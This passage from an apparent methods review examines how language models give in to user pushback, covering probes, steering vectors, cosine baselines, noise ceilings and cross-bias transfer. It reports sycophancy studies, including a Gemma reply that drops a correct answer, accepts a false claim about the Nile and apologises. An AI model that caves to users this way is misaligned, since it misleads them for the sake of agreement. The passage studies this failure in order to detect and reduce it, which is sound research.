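| Random direction, feed-forward blocks | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Gemma, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6 percent accurate, yet steering along the residual-stream direction did not reduce the failures. In Llama, this kind of steering reduced them by 7.5 percentage points, but random directions elsewhere in the network did about as well. Only attention-head steering clearly beat the random directions in both models.

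The example dialogues in the paper include the model's second answer, which in the sycophantic case opens by agreeing with the user and apologising. If the probes use activations from that answer, their high accuracy may come from detecting the apology. A direction that detects an apology does not necessarily control the decision that led to it.

Other work reports the same gap on different tasks. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation (r = −0.002) between a probe's confidence on a medical question and the effect of steering on that question. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction in a Gemma model worked as a probe on new prompts but did not reliably control the model's choices about risk. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which directions make a model perform a task that the logit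 lens cannot decode from its hidden states. The logit lens reads a hidden state through the model's own output layer. Decoding and steering therefore have to be tested separately.

### A validation protocol

Even the decoding result can be an illusion. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answer trivia questions and then answer again after one of four scripted objections. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 and 43.1 percent of cases. The authors looked for a direction behind these changes in the hidden state just before the second answer, using this protocol:

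1. **Match within questions.** For each question with both a flip and a hold (a correct answer that the model kept), subtract the average state of the holds from that of the flips. Average these differences over the questions. Features that depend only on the question cancel out.
2. **Hold out whole questions.** Compute the direction without one question, score that question's prompts, and repeat for every question. Holding out single prompts would leak information, because prompts about the same question are nearly identical.
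3. **Shuffle the labels.** Permute the labels within each question 20 times and rerun the procedure, to see what AUROC it produces when there is nothing to find.
4. **Run a positive control.** Use the same procedure to find a direction that must exist, in this case the one between prompts with and without an objection.
5. **Apply a threshold set in advance.** The AUROC must be at least 0.70 and must exceed the shuffled average by more than two standard deviations.
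6. **Intervene only if the direction passes,** and do so on questions kept aside for this purpose.

In a pilot on Qwen with 26 flips and 26 holds, a direction scored 0.81 on the prompts used to compute it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Each prompt makes up 1/26 of its class average, so the direction partly reflects that prompt's accidental features, and a hidden state of 1,536 numbers has many such features. With all the data, the best held-out AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen, barely above the shuffled-label threshold, and 0.55 for Llama, below it. The positive control scored 1.000 in both models. Neither direction passed, so the interventions were not run.

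The result does not extend to larger models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight models in a follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, and found no passing direction below 7 billion parameters. All three larger models passed: Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710). Projecting the direction out of Qwen2.5-7B lowered its flip rate from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The same edit did not lower the rate in Llama-3.1-8B, where the estimated change was +1.4 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.0 to +4.8).

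The authors also projected out the direction that had failed in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no significant effect. They conclude that the margin by which a direction passes the threshold predicts whether removing it has an effect. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B (−5.9 to +2.1 points) includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B.

Because this design used each type of objection only once per question, a flip and a hold matched within a question always followed different objections, so the direction may partly encode the objections' wording. Gupta and colleagues have the opposite problem, because they keep the cue type fixed while the questions vary. Asking each question with several wordings of the same cue would come closer to controlling for both.

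Leaving out whole datasets is a stricter test than leaving out questions, but Gupta and colleagues report no positive control for their directions and no threshold set in advance. If we apply the 0.70 threshold to their 29 LODO averages, five fall below it: Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares in Llama, Distractor Argument and Wrong Few-Shot in Mistral, and Spurious Few-Shot Squares in OLMo. All the averages for Qwen and Gemma pass. If the biases look less related in Llama than in Qwen, some of the difference may come from Llama's noisier directions.

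## Comparing directions by cosine similarity

The directions for Suggested Answer and Wrong Few-Shot have a cosine of 0.836 in Qwen and 0.099 in Llama. To interpret these numbers, we need to know what cosine two unrelated directions would have by chance, and what cosine two noisy estimates of the same direction would have. These values are the bottom and top of the scale, and noise often puts the top well below 1.

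### The chance baseline

The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors with $d$ coordinates has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) shows. Each coordinate has an average square of $1/d$, so the product of two matching coordinates has a mean of zero and a variance of $1/d^2$. The cosine is the sum of $d$ such products, so its variance is $1/d$. The standard deviation is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of one Llama layer and about 0.003 for all 32 layers joined together.

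Almost any cosine looks significant against this baseline. For example, Distractor Fact and Wrong Few-Shot have a cosine of −0.095 in Llama, which is 34 standard deviations below zero. The baseline is too weak because random vectors spread their length evenly over all coordinates, unlike real hidden states.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined word representations in four older transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine similarity between words. These dimensions have averages far from zero and unusually high variance. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99 percent of it.

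The large averages do not affect a difference of means. Any constant offset appears in both class averages and cancels in the subtraction, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out. The high variance does not cancel. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 64 and so contributes half of the total variance. Two directions computed from pure noise would then typically have a cosine of about 0.34, positive or negative, more than twenty times the baseline of 0.016.

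The baseline of 0.003 for joined layers is also too low because it treats the layers as independent. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. If all 32 layers were identical, the joined cosine would equal the cosine in one layer, and its spread would be 0.016 rather than 0.003.

Directions computed for real concepts give a more realistic baseline. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts from short stories. The vector for warmth versus coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035, although most of them have little to do with warmth. For biases, one could also shuffle the flipped and resisted labels within each source, recompute all the directions and record how widely their cosines vary. Shuffling keeps the large coordinates and the overlap between layers, so the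 baseline includes their effects.

### The noise ceiling

Two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1, because each comes from a limited sample. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for the cosine to expect. Take $n$ prompts in each class, split each class into halves, and compute a difference of means from each half. If every coordinate varies equally and independently within a class, the expected cosine is

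$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between the true class averages divided by the standard deviation of a single coordinate. With 1,024 prompts per class, 4,096 dimensions and $\rho = 4$, $\kappa$ is 4 and the expected cosine is 0.5. Someone who did not know this might conclude that the two halves represent only partly related things. In the paper's data, the formula predicted the measured agreement between halves to within 0.0008.

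Researchers can also measure this agreement directly and use it as a ceiling. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this for two directions from a medical task. The researchers split the patients into halves, computed each direction once per half, and compared the cosine between the two directions with each direction's agreement across the halves. The ceiling can vary a lot within one study. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors*, most directions had split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but some image directions fell as low as 0.45.

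An estimate from half the data is noisier than one from the full dataset, so split-half agreement understates how reliable the full estimate is. The usual remedy, the Spearman–Brown correction, assumes that each measurement is a shared signal plus independent noise of constant variance, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains for brain recordings.

The same correction works with datasets in place of halves. Gupta and colleagues compute each of their six main biases on four datasets. Let $r$ be the average cosine between the four unit-length directions for one bias. The shared signal then makes up a fraction $r$ of each direction's squared length, and noise makes up the remaining $1 - r$. Averaging the four directions keeps the signal and reduces the noise to $(1-r)/4$, so the signal's share of the average, called its reliability, is

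$$R = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/4} = \frac{4r}{1+3r}$$

The noise ceiling for two biases $A$ and $B$ is $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$. Dividing the observed cosine by this ceiling estimates what the cosine would be without noise.

This ceiling counts both real differences between datasets and the effects of small samples as noise, which makes sense if the aim is to find a direction that represents the bias itself rather than one set of questions.

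### Qwen and Llama compared

The 25 sources form 300 pairs, of which 36 share a bias and 264 do not. In Qwen, the average cosine similarity is 0.689 for pairs with the same bias and 0.337 for pairs with different biases. In Llama, the averages are 0.467 and 0.068. Directions from sources with the same bias are much more alike in both models, so each direction contains something specific to its bias.

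Llama's lower average cosine within biases means its directions are noisier, which also reduces its cosines across biases. Dividing the across-bias average by the within-bias average roughly adjusts for this noise and gives 0.49 for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama. Noise therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference between the models.

The averages conceal large differences between biases. Gupta and colleagues report $r$ for each bias but do not correct for noise. The reliabilities below are new calculations from their published values:

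| Bias | Llama $r$ | Llama $R$ | Qwen $r$ | Qwen $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | 0.622 | 0.87 | 0.781 | 0.93 |
| Post Hoc | 0.771 | 0.93 | 0.693 | 0.90 |
| Distractor Fact | 0.546 | 0.83 | 0.755 | 0.92 |
| Distractor Argument | 0.419 | 0.74 | 0.461 | 0.77 |
| Wrong Few-Shot | 0.230 | 0.54 | 0.739 | 0.92 |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 0.217 | 0.53 | 0.702 | 0.90 |

Most of the similarity in Qwen comes from four biases: Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares. The next table gives the observed cosines for the six pairs that these biases form, as Gupta and colleagues report them, and the values after dividing by the noise ceiling:

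| Pair | Qwen, observed | Qwen, corrected | Llama, observed | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor Fact, Suggested Answer | 0.850 | 0.91 | 0.556 | 0.66 |
| Suggested Answer, Wrong Few-Shot | 0.836 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot | 0.789 | 0.86 | −0.095 | −0.14 |
| Wrong Few-Shot, Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 0.783 | 0.86 | −0.002 | 0.00 |
| Suggested Answer, Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 0.733 | 0.80 | 0.042 | 0.06 |
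| Distractor Fact, Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 0.716 | 0.78 | −0.003 | 0.00 |

For Suggested Answer and Wrong Few-Shot in Llama, the reliabilities are 0.868 and 0.544, so the noise ceiling is √(0.868 × 0.544) = 0.69. The corrected cosine is 0.099 / 0.69, or about 0.14. In Qwen, the ceiling is 0.93 and the corrected cosine is 0.836 / 0.93, or about 0.90. Noise does not explain the gap between the models for this pair, because a true cosine of 0.90 in Llama would produce the observed 0.099 only if the ceiling were about 0.11.

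Distractor Fact and Suggested Answer are the one clear exception in Llama. Their corrected cosine is 0.66, so they are fairly closely related in this model as well. This is easy to miss in the averages because the cosines between individual sources across the four biases average only 0.068, and this pair contributes almost all of that.

### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes the four datasets are equally noisy, but Llama's LogiQA directions come from far fewer prompts than its MMLU directions. Each $r$ is also an average of only six cosines, so the reliabilities are approximate. The second decimal place of a corrected cosine therefore means little, but the gap between 0.14 and 0.90 is much too large to be explained by these errors.

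The assumption of independent noise is more doubtful, because the directions for different biases are computed from many of the same questions. Chance features of these questions can make two directions more similar, and this effect can be large. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the speakers they shared. When each direction was computed from different speakers, two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, while directions for "angry" and "surprise" had a cosine of 0.60, so the two emotions were almost indistinguishable.

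Shared questions cannot account for most of Qwen's cluster. Across the four biases, the 96 pairs of sources with different biases have an average cosine of 0.634. Only 24 of these pairs use the same dataset for both biases. Even if all 24 had a cosine of 1, the other 72 would still average 0.51. But question difficulty could still contribute, because it can affect every dataset.

*From Stories to Features* handles shared noise better by splitting each concept's stories into halves and comparing one concept's direction from one half with another concept's direction from the other half. Gupta and colleagues could do the same with two biases by computing each bias's direction from a different set of questions.

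### Testing a cluster on the data that suggested it

Gupta and colleagues compared the 96 pairs inside the cluster with the other 168 pairs of sources with different biases. In Qwen, the average cosine similarity was 0.634 inside the cluster and 0.168 outside. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another, gave p = 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸. In Llama, both averages were 0.068, with p = 0.68.

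The p-value for Qwen greatly overstates the evidence, because the four biases were chosen for their high cosines and the same cosines were then used to test whether they were high. Even if the cosines were random, the four biases with the highest average would often pass this test. The paper acknowledges this and calls the p-value "descriptive rather than confirmatory".

The test also treats the pairs as independent, but the 96 pairs inside the cluster come from only 16 sources, each of which appears in 12 pairs. If noise tilts one source's direction, 12 cosines change together. Counting pairs of biases instead of pairs of sources leaves six pairs inside the cluster and fifteen outside. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, reached if all six ranked above all fifteen, would then be 1 in 54,264, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even this is too small, because pairs that share a bias are not independent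 either.

The comparison group probably also exaggerates the contrast. Of the 168 outside pairs, 24 involve Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight, whose direction in Qwen comes from 8 flipped and 14 resisted prompts. A direction estimated from so few prompts is noisy, which pulls its cosines towards zero and probably lowers the outside average.

As an alternative, Gupta and colleagues rank the cluster among all 35 groups of four biases that can be drawn from the seven. This method keeps the cosine matrix intact, so it does not require the pairs to be independent. The cluster ranks first in Qwen and 19th in Llama.

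The cluster's first place in Qwen is not surprising, because it was chosen for its high cosines. Even without that problem, the ranking could not give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.03, because there are only 35 possible groups. In models with only six usable biases, there are 15 possible groups, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.07.

Llama is a fairer test because the cluster was chosen from Qwen's data. The rank of 19th suggests that Qwen's cluster does not carry over to Llama, but it does not rule out other clusters in Llama. The ranking also uses uncorrected cosines, which disadvantages groups with noisy directions. Llama's two least reliable directions, Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares, are both in this cluster. Correcting for noise might raise the cluster's rank, but it would not make the near-zero cosines in the table large.

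A stronger test of Qwen's cluster would choose the four biases using two datasets, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, then test the cluster on LogiQA and TruthfulQA. Gupta and colleagues instead use cross-probe transfer as independent confirmation. This method measures predictions instead of angles, but it uses the same prompts and directions, so it cannot remove a confound that affects all of them.

### Large layers dominate a joined direction

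The cosine of two joined directions, as noted earlier, is a weighted sum of the cosines in the individual layers. The weights come from the lengths of the vectors:

$$\cos(d_A, d_B) = \sum_\ell a_\ell\, b_\ell \cos_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the lengths of the two directions' parts in layer $\ell$, so layers with longer parts count for more. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that hidden states grow in length as they pass through the network. If the gap between flipped and resisted prompts grows with them, the last layers will dominate the joined cosine.

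In a two-layer model, for example, the flipped and resisted averages for both biases might be 1 unit apart in the early layer and 10 units apart in the late layer. If the two biases' directions have a cosine of 0.9 in the early layer and 0.1 in the late layer, the joined cosine is (1 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 101, or about 0.11, even though the directions are similar in the early layer. Scaling each layer's part to the same length before joining would give 0.5.

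The probes worked best in the middle of the network. Two biases could share a direction there and still have a low joined cosine. Gupta and colleagues do not report cosines for individual layers, so this remains possible for Llama.

### Rescaling the coordinates changes the angle

A cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate. The earlier example had a guess direction $g$ = (0.6, 0.8) and a fabricated-answer direction $f$ = (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.6. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4, $g$ becomes (0.6, 3.2) and the cosine falls to 0.18. If we multiply the first coordinate by 4 instead, the cosine rises to 0.95. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave all cosines unchanged.

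This would not matter if the model's training fixed the scale of each coordinate, but Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that it does not do so at the model's output. There, the model multiplies its final hidden state $\lambda$ by a vector $\gamma$ for each possible next token, and the products determine the probabilities. One can transform every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by the inverse of its transpose:

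$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1}A\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

All the products stay the same, so the model's predictions do too, but the angles between the $\gamma$ vectors change. We therefore cannot determine from the predictions which angles are correct.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, a word's language (English or French) can vary independently of its gender (male or female). Under some assumptions, one suitable choice is

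$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which the token vectors vary a lot. The researchers tested this "causal inner product" on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, had clearly larger values.

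A change of this kind can reverse the conclusion about two directions. If we use $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the inner product, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the four guess prompts calculated earlier, the cosine between $g$ and $f$ changes from 0.6 to −0.89, even though the directions and the model are the same.

However, there is no established alternative for bias directions. Park and colleagues derived their inner product for the output layer and say they do not address intermediate layers, where the bias directions are strongest. One could substitute the covariance of the hidden states at an intermediate layer, but their proof would not cover that.

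Golechha and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the causal inner product makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular, whether or not the concepts are independent. They applied it to vectors for joy and sadness, which should point in roughly opposite directions, and found them nearly perpendicular. They got similar results for categories of random objects and for token vectors that had never been trained. A cosine near zero under this inner product is therefore poor evidence that two biases are separate. A high cosine would be more informative, since the method tends to push values towards zero.

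How informative cosine similarity is also depends on where in the model researchers read the vectors. Inside an attention block, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by multiplying them together. Yao and colleagues point out that a change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys, leaving the model's output the same, so researchers can't conclude anything definite about what the model computes from cosines among keys alone. Gupta and colleagues use vectors from the residual stream, which does not have this particular problem.

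A simpler adjustment is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For a difference of means, only the division affects the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardised cosines matched human judgements of word similarity more closely than unstandardised ones. They also set individual coordinates to zero and found that the coordinates that dominated the cosines were not the ones that most changed the model's predictions.

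A few large coordinates might be inflating Qwen's cosines. A coordinate that pushed all of Qwen's directions the same way would raise every cosine, but the pairs outside the cluster average only 0.168, so such a coordinate would have to affect mainly the four biases in the cluster. This could be tested by standardising the coordinates and recomputing the cosine matrix at the layer where each model's probes worked best. The same test would show whether the gap between the models depends on the layers with the longest vectors.

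## Testing each bias's probe on the other biases

Two bias directions can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in the part that predicts flips. Cross-probe transfer tests whether one bias's direction predicts flips on another bias's prompts.

### The transfer matrix

Repeating this test for every pair of biases gives a matrix. Each row belongs to the bias that supplied the direction, and each column to the bias whose flips the direction has to predict. The earlier example with two-number hidden states gives these AUROCs:

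| Direction from | Flips caused by the guess | Flips caused by the fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fabricated answer | 0.75 | 1 |

Both transfer values are 0.75, but the useful comparison for each is the diagonal value in its column, which is the score of the tested bias's own probe. The fabricated-answer direction predicts the guess flips as well as the guess direction does, but the guess direction predicts the fabricated-answer flips much less well than the fabricated-answer direction, which separates them perfectly.

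Sadeghi and Becker make this comparison by calculating how much of the own probe's above-chance performance the transferred probe keeps:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{B \to B} - 0.5}$$

$A \to B$ means that a direction from bias $A$ is tested on bias $B$. The share is 1 for the fabricated-answer direction and 0.5 for the guess direction. Sadeghi and Becker use this measure for probes transferred from one language model to another. They decided in advance to call a share of at least 0.8 strong and one below 0.5 weak, but they describe these thresholds as round values rather than estimates.

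Gupta and colleagues put LODO values on the diagonal of their matrix. Every other cell is an average over the tested bias's datasets, with a 95 percent interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. That multiplier suits large samples, but the standard multiplier for four datasets is 3.18, so the intervals should be about 60 percent wider.

Some columns contain too few prompts to be informative. Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight has a single dataset, so it has no diagonal value and no spread across datasets. In Qwen, its column depends on 8 flipped and 14 resisted prompts. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the standard deviation of the AUROC for a useless probe:

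$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{flipped}} + n_{\text{resisted}} + 1}{12\, n_{\text{flipped}}\, n_{\text{resisted}}}}$$

With 8 and 14 prompts, the standard error around a chance score of 0.5 is 0.13, so a direction unrelated to the bias could easily score 0.37 or 0.63. Hai and Li argue that a chance-level result from such a small test shows only that the test was too weak to find anything.

### Why transfer can be better in one direction

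Transfer from bias $A$ to bias $B$ often differs from transfer from $B$ to $A$, and the cause can be as simple as a difference in noise. Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brain scans, training a classifier on one set of activity patterns and testing it on another. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) simulated two datasets with the same underlying signal but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier dataset and testing on the cleaner one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points in some settings. A similar asymmetry appeared at equal noise levels when the signal in one dataset covered only part of the area it covered in the other. Earlier studies had sometimes interpreted such asymmetries as evidence about which neurons represent what.

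In a matrix of biases, a bias whose flips are hard to predict has low values throughout its column, and a bias with a noisy direction has low values throughout its row. Comparing each cell with the score of the tested bias's own probe adjusts for the column effect but not the row effect. For example, Llama's direction for Spurious Few-Shot Squares is so noisy that a low score on another bias is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

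### From cosine to AUROC

Under simple assumptions, the cosine between two directions determines how well one transfers to the other. Suppose that the flipped and resisted prompts of bias $B$ form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\Delta$ be the vector from the resisted average to the flipped average. Pick one flipped and one resisted prompt at random and score both along a direction $w$. The difference between their scores has mean $w^\top \Delta$ and variance $2 w^\top \Sigma w$, because each prompt contributes its own variance. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

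$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \Delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Hai and Li prove this formula and build their theory on it.

Now suppose that the clouds are round, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that $w$ has length one. The denominator is then $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ for every $w$. If $w$ is $B$'s own direction, it points along $\Delta$, and the numerator is the length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$. If $w$ is $A$'s direction, the numerator is $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ times the cosine between the two directions. Taking the inverse of $\Phi$ on both sides gives

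$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{A \to B}) = \cos(d_A, d_B) \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_{B \to B})$$

In Qwen, Wrong Few-Shot's own AUROC is 0.83, and its direction has a cosine of 0.836 with the Suggested Answer direction. Multiplying this cosine by $\Phi^{-1}(0.83)$, which is 0.954, gives 0.798. The Suggested Answer probe should therefore score $\Phi(0.798)$, or about 0.79, on Wrong Few-Shot flips. For the Wrong Few-Shot probe on Suggested Answer flips, Suggested Answer's own AUROC of 0.87 gives a prediction of 0.83. The cosine is the same in both cases, so the predictions differ only because the two biases' own AUROCs differ. These predictions, and those in the next table, are new calculations from published values, not results that Gupta and colleagues report.

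The formula also shows that raw AUROCs make easily predicted biases look more closely related than they are, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. With a cosine of 0.5, a bias whose own probe scores 0.98 gets a transfer AUROC of 0.85, which keeps 73 percent of the above-chance performance. A bias whose own probe scores 0.70 gets 0.60, which keeps 52 percent.

### Transfer in Qwen and Llama

The four biases that form Qwen's cluster (Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares) give twelve transfer cells in each model. The first, fourth, fifth and sixth rows below come from Gupta and colleagues, and the first row averages their values for the four biases. The second and third rows are predictions from the cosines.

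| Twelve cells within the four-bias set | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC of the biases' own probes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Average transfer predicted from the cosines | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| The same, corrected for noise | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Average transfer measured | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Range measured | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| Cells whose interval lies wholly above 0.5 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

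Qwen's transferred probes keep about 92 percent of the above-chance performance of the biases' own probes, which is strong sharing by Sadeghi and Becker's thresholds. Llama's keep about 24 percent, which is weak sharing. Qwen's result also holds with wider intervals. Gupta and colleagues give half-widths of at most 0.05 for Qwen's twelve cells. The larger multiplier raises that maximum to about 0.08, and the lowest cell is 0.74.

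The noise correction divides the cosine by $\sqrt{R_B R'_B}$, which adjusts for noise in both the cosine and the tested bias's own probe. Here $R_B$ is the reliability of $B$'s direction over four datasets and $R'_B$ is its reliability over the three used in the LODO test, both taken from the previous section.

With this correction, the predicted averages are within about 0.01 of the measured ones. The transfer matrix therefore adds little independent evidence for Qwen's cluster, because its averages mostly follow from the cosines and the diagonal. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a similar agreement across the layers of one model, where probes transferred well within the same block of late layers that had high cosines between their directions.

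The agreement rules out the possibility that Qwen's high cosines came from a large coordinate unrelated to flipping. If they had, the directions would be similar but would not predict each other's flips.

In Llama, the two cells above chance in the four-bias set are probably those between Distractor Fact and Suggested Answer, for which the cosine predicts 0.65 and 0.70. It predicts 0.47 to 0.54 for the other ten. Outside the set, 7 of Llama's 18 cells are above chance, compared with 2 of 12 inside it. So some of Llama's biases predict each other's flips to some extent, but they aren't the ones that cluster in Qwen.

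### A direction pooled from the other biases

Pairwise transfer can miss a weak component that all the biases share, because each direction mixes it with parts specific to one bias. Averaging several directions makes the shared component larger relative to the specific parts. For example, if every pair among six directions has a cosine of 0.5, the average of any five has a cosine of 0.65 with the sixth.

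Gupta and colleagues ran this test on Llama and Qwen. They computed a pooled direction from all the biases except one and tested it on the omitted bias. The training and test prompts used different questions, so chance features of shared questions could not inflate the transfer score.

The left-out bias's own direction did better than the pooled direction in every case Gupta and colleagues evaluated, although the pooled direction transferred better on Qwen than on Llama. They conclude that a single generic direction for "follow the context" is not enough to explain the biases. This is fairly strong evidence against one shared direction. If there were one, the pooled direction should have matched or beaten the bias's own, because it draws on several times as many prompts. The result is still compatible with a shared component plus parts specific to each bias. For instance, if the pairwise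 cosine is 0.5 and the bias's own direction has an AUROC of 0.83, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.73 for the pooled direction.

The paper describes no such separation of questions for the pairwise matrix. If the same questions appear in training and testing there, the transfer cells have an advantage that the LODO diagonal lacks. That would make Llama's weak transfer even more convincing, but it may also slightly inflate how close Qwen's transferred probes come to each bias's own probe.

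### Factual and opinion sycophancy as a double dissociation

Baez and colleagues ask the same question about two kinds of sycophancy, using both probe transfer and steering. They look for a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injuries. Some patients understand speech but can barely produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

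In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model takes a neutral position on a user's strong opinion and then adopts it. Baez and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 3,000 opening exchanges of each kind. They followed each exchange with an objection picked at random from a list of ten, such as "No, that's not true", and had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B reply. In one factual example, the user claims that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria. After the objection, Gemma tells the user they are right and apologises for giving incorrect information.

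GPT-5-mini then cut each reply to the part that states a position, and GPT-5 labelled it as sycophantic, not sycophantic or neither. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. The final datasets have 500 examples per class for each kind of sycophancy, balanced for average length. Before balancing, Gemma gave sycophantic replies to 74 percent of the factual prompts and 26 percent of the opinion prompts, while Llama did so for 34 and 44 percent, respectively.

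The researchers trained logistic probes on hidden states at the end of the reply. Rows in this table show the training data and columns the test data:

| Probe trained on | Gemma, factual | Gemma, opinion | Llama, factual | Llama, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues compare each transferred probe's score with its score on the kind of sycophancy it was trained on. For Gemma, the drops are 0.07 and 0.06, which they describe as consistently minimal. The drops are less even when each transferred probe is compared with the probe trained on the kind being tested. The factual probe is only 0.02 worse than the opinion probe on opinion sycophancy, but the opinion probe is 0.11 worse than the factual probe on factual sycophancy. For Llama, the drops are large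 either way, at 0.31 on opinion sycophancy and 0.21 on factual sycophancy.

The probe trained on half of each dataset works well in both models, including Llama, where the separate probes transfer poorly. A single probe can detect two behaviours by combining two separate signals, so its success on both is no evidence that they share a direction. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the tested bias out of the pooled training data.

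For steering, Baez and colleagues computed difference-of-means vectors at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. They chose these layers because steering each kind of sycophancy with its own vector had the largest effect there. The table gives the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Vector | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | Factual | 68 | 22 |
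| Factual sycophancy | Opinion | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Opinion | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy | Factual | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two vectors are interchangeable, and their cosine is +0.84. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11, and each behaviour responds two to three times as strongly to its own vector. This suggests a double dissociation in Llama but doesn't meet the strict definition, because each vector also changes the other behaviour. The 11-point effect is also erratic. A linear fit of the sycophancy rate against steering strength explains only about half of the variation, compared with more than 90 percent in the other cases. Baez and colleagues report no random vector for comparison, so some of the crossover might come from steering disturbing the model in general.

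They also plotted both models' final-layer hidden states along the direction that best separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies. In Llama, the two classes are 6.4 within-class standard deviations apart along this direction, which would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1, but the probes reached only 0.91 and 0.92 on held-out examples. The clean separation in the plots is probably due to overfitting, because with 2,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, some direction separates almost any labelling of the data.

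Finally, the researchers tested whether two vectors with separate strengths reduce Llama's sycophancy more than one vector computed from both kinds of example. They counted only settings where at most 10 percent of replies were unclassifiable. The lowest rate of factual sycophancy was 11 percent with the combined vector and 9 percent with two vectors. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 14 percent with the combined vector and 7 percent with two.

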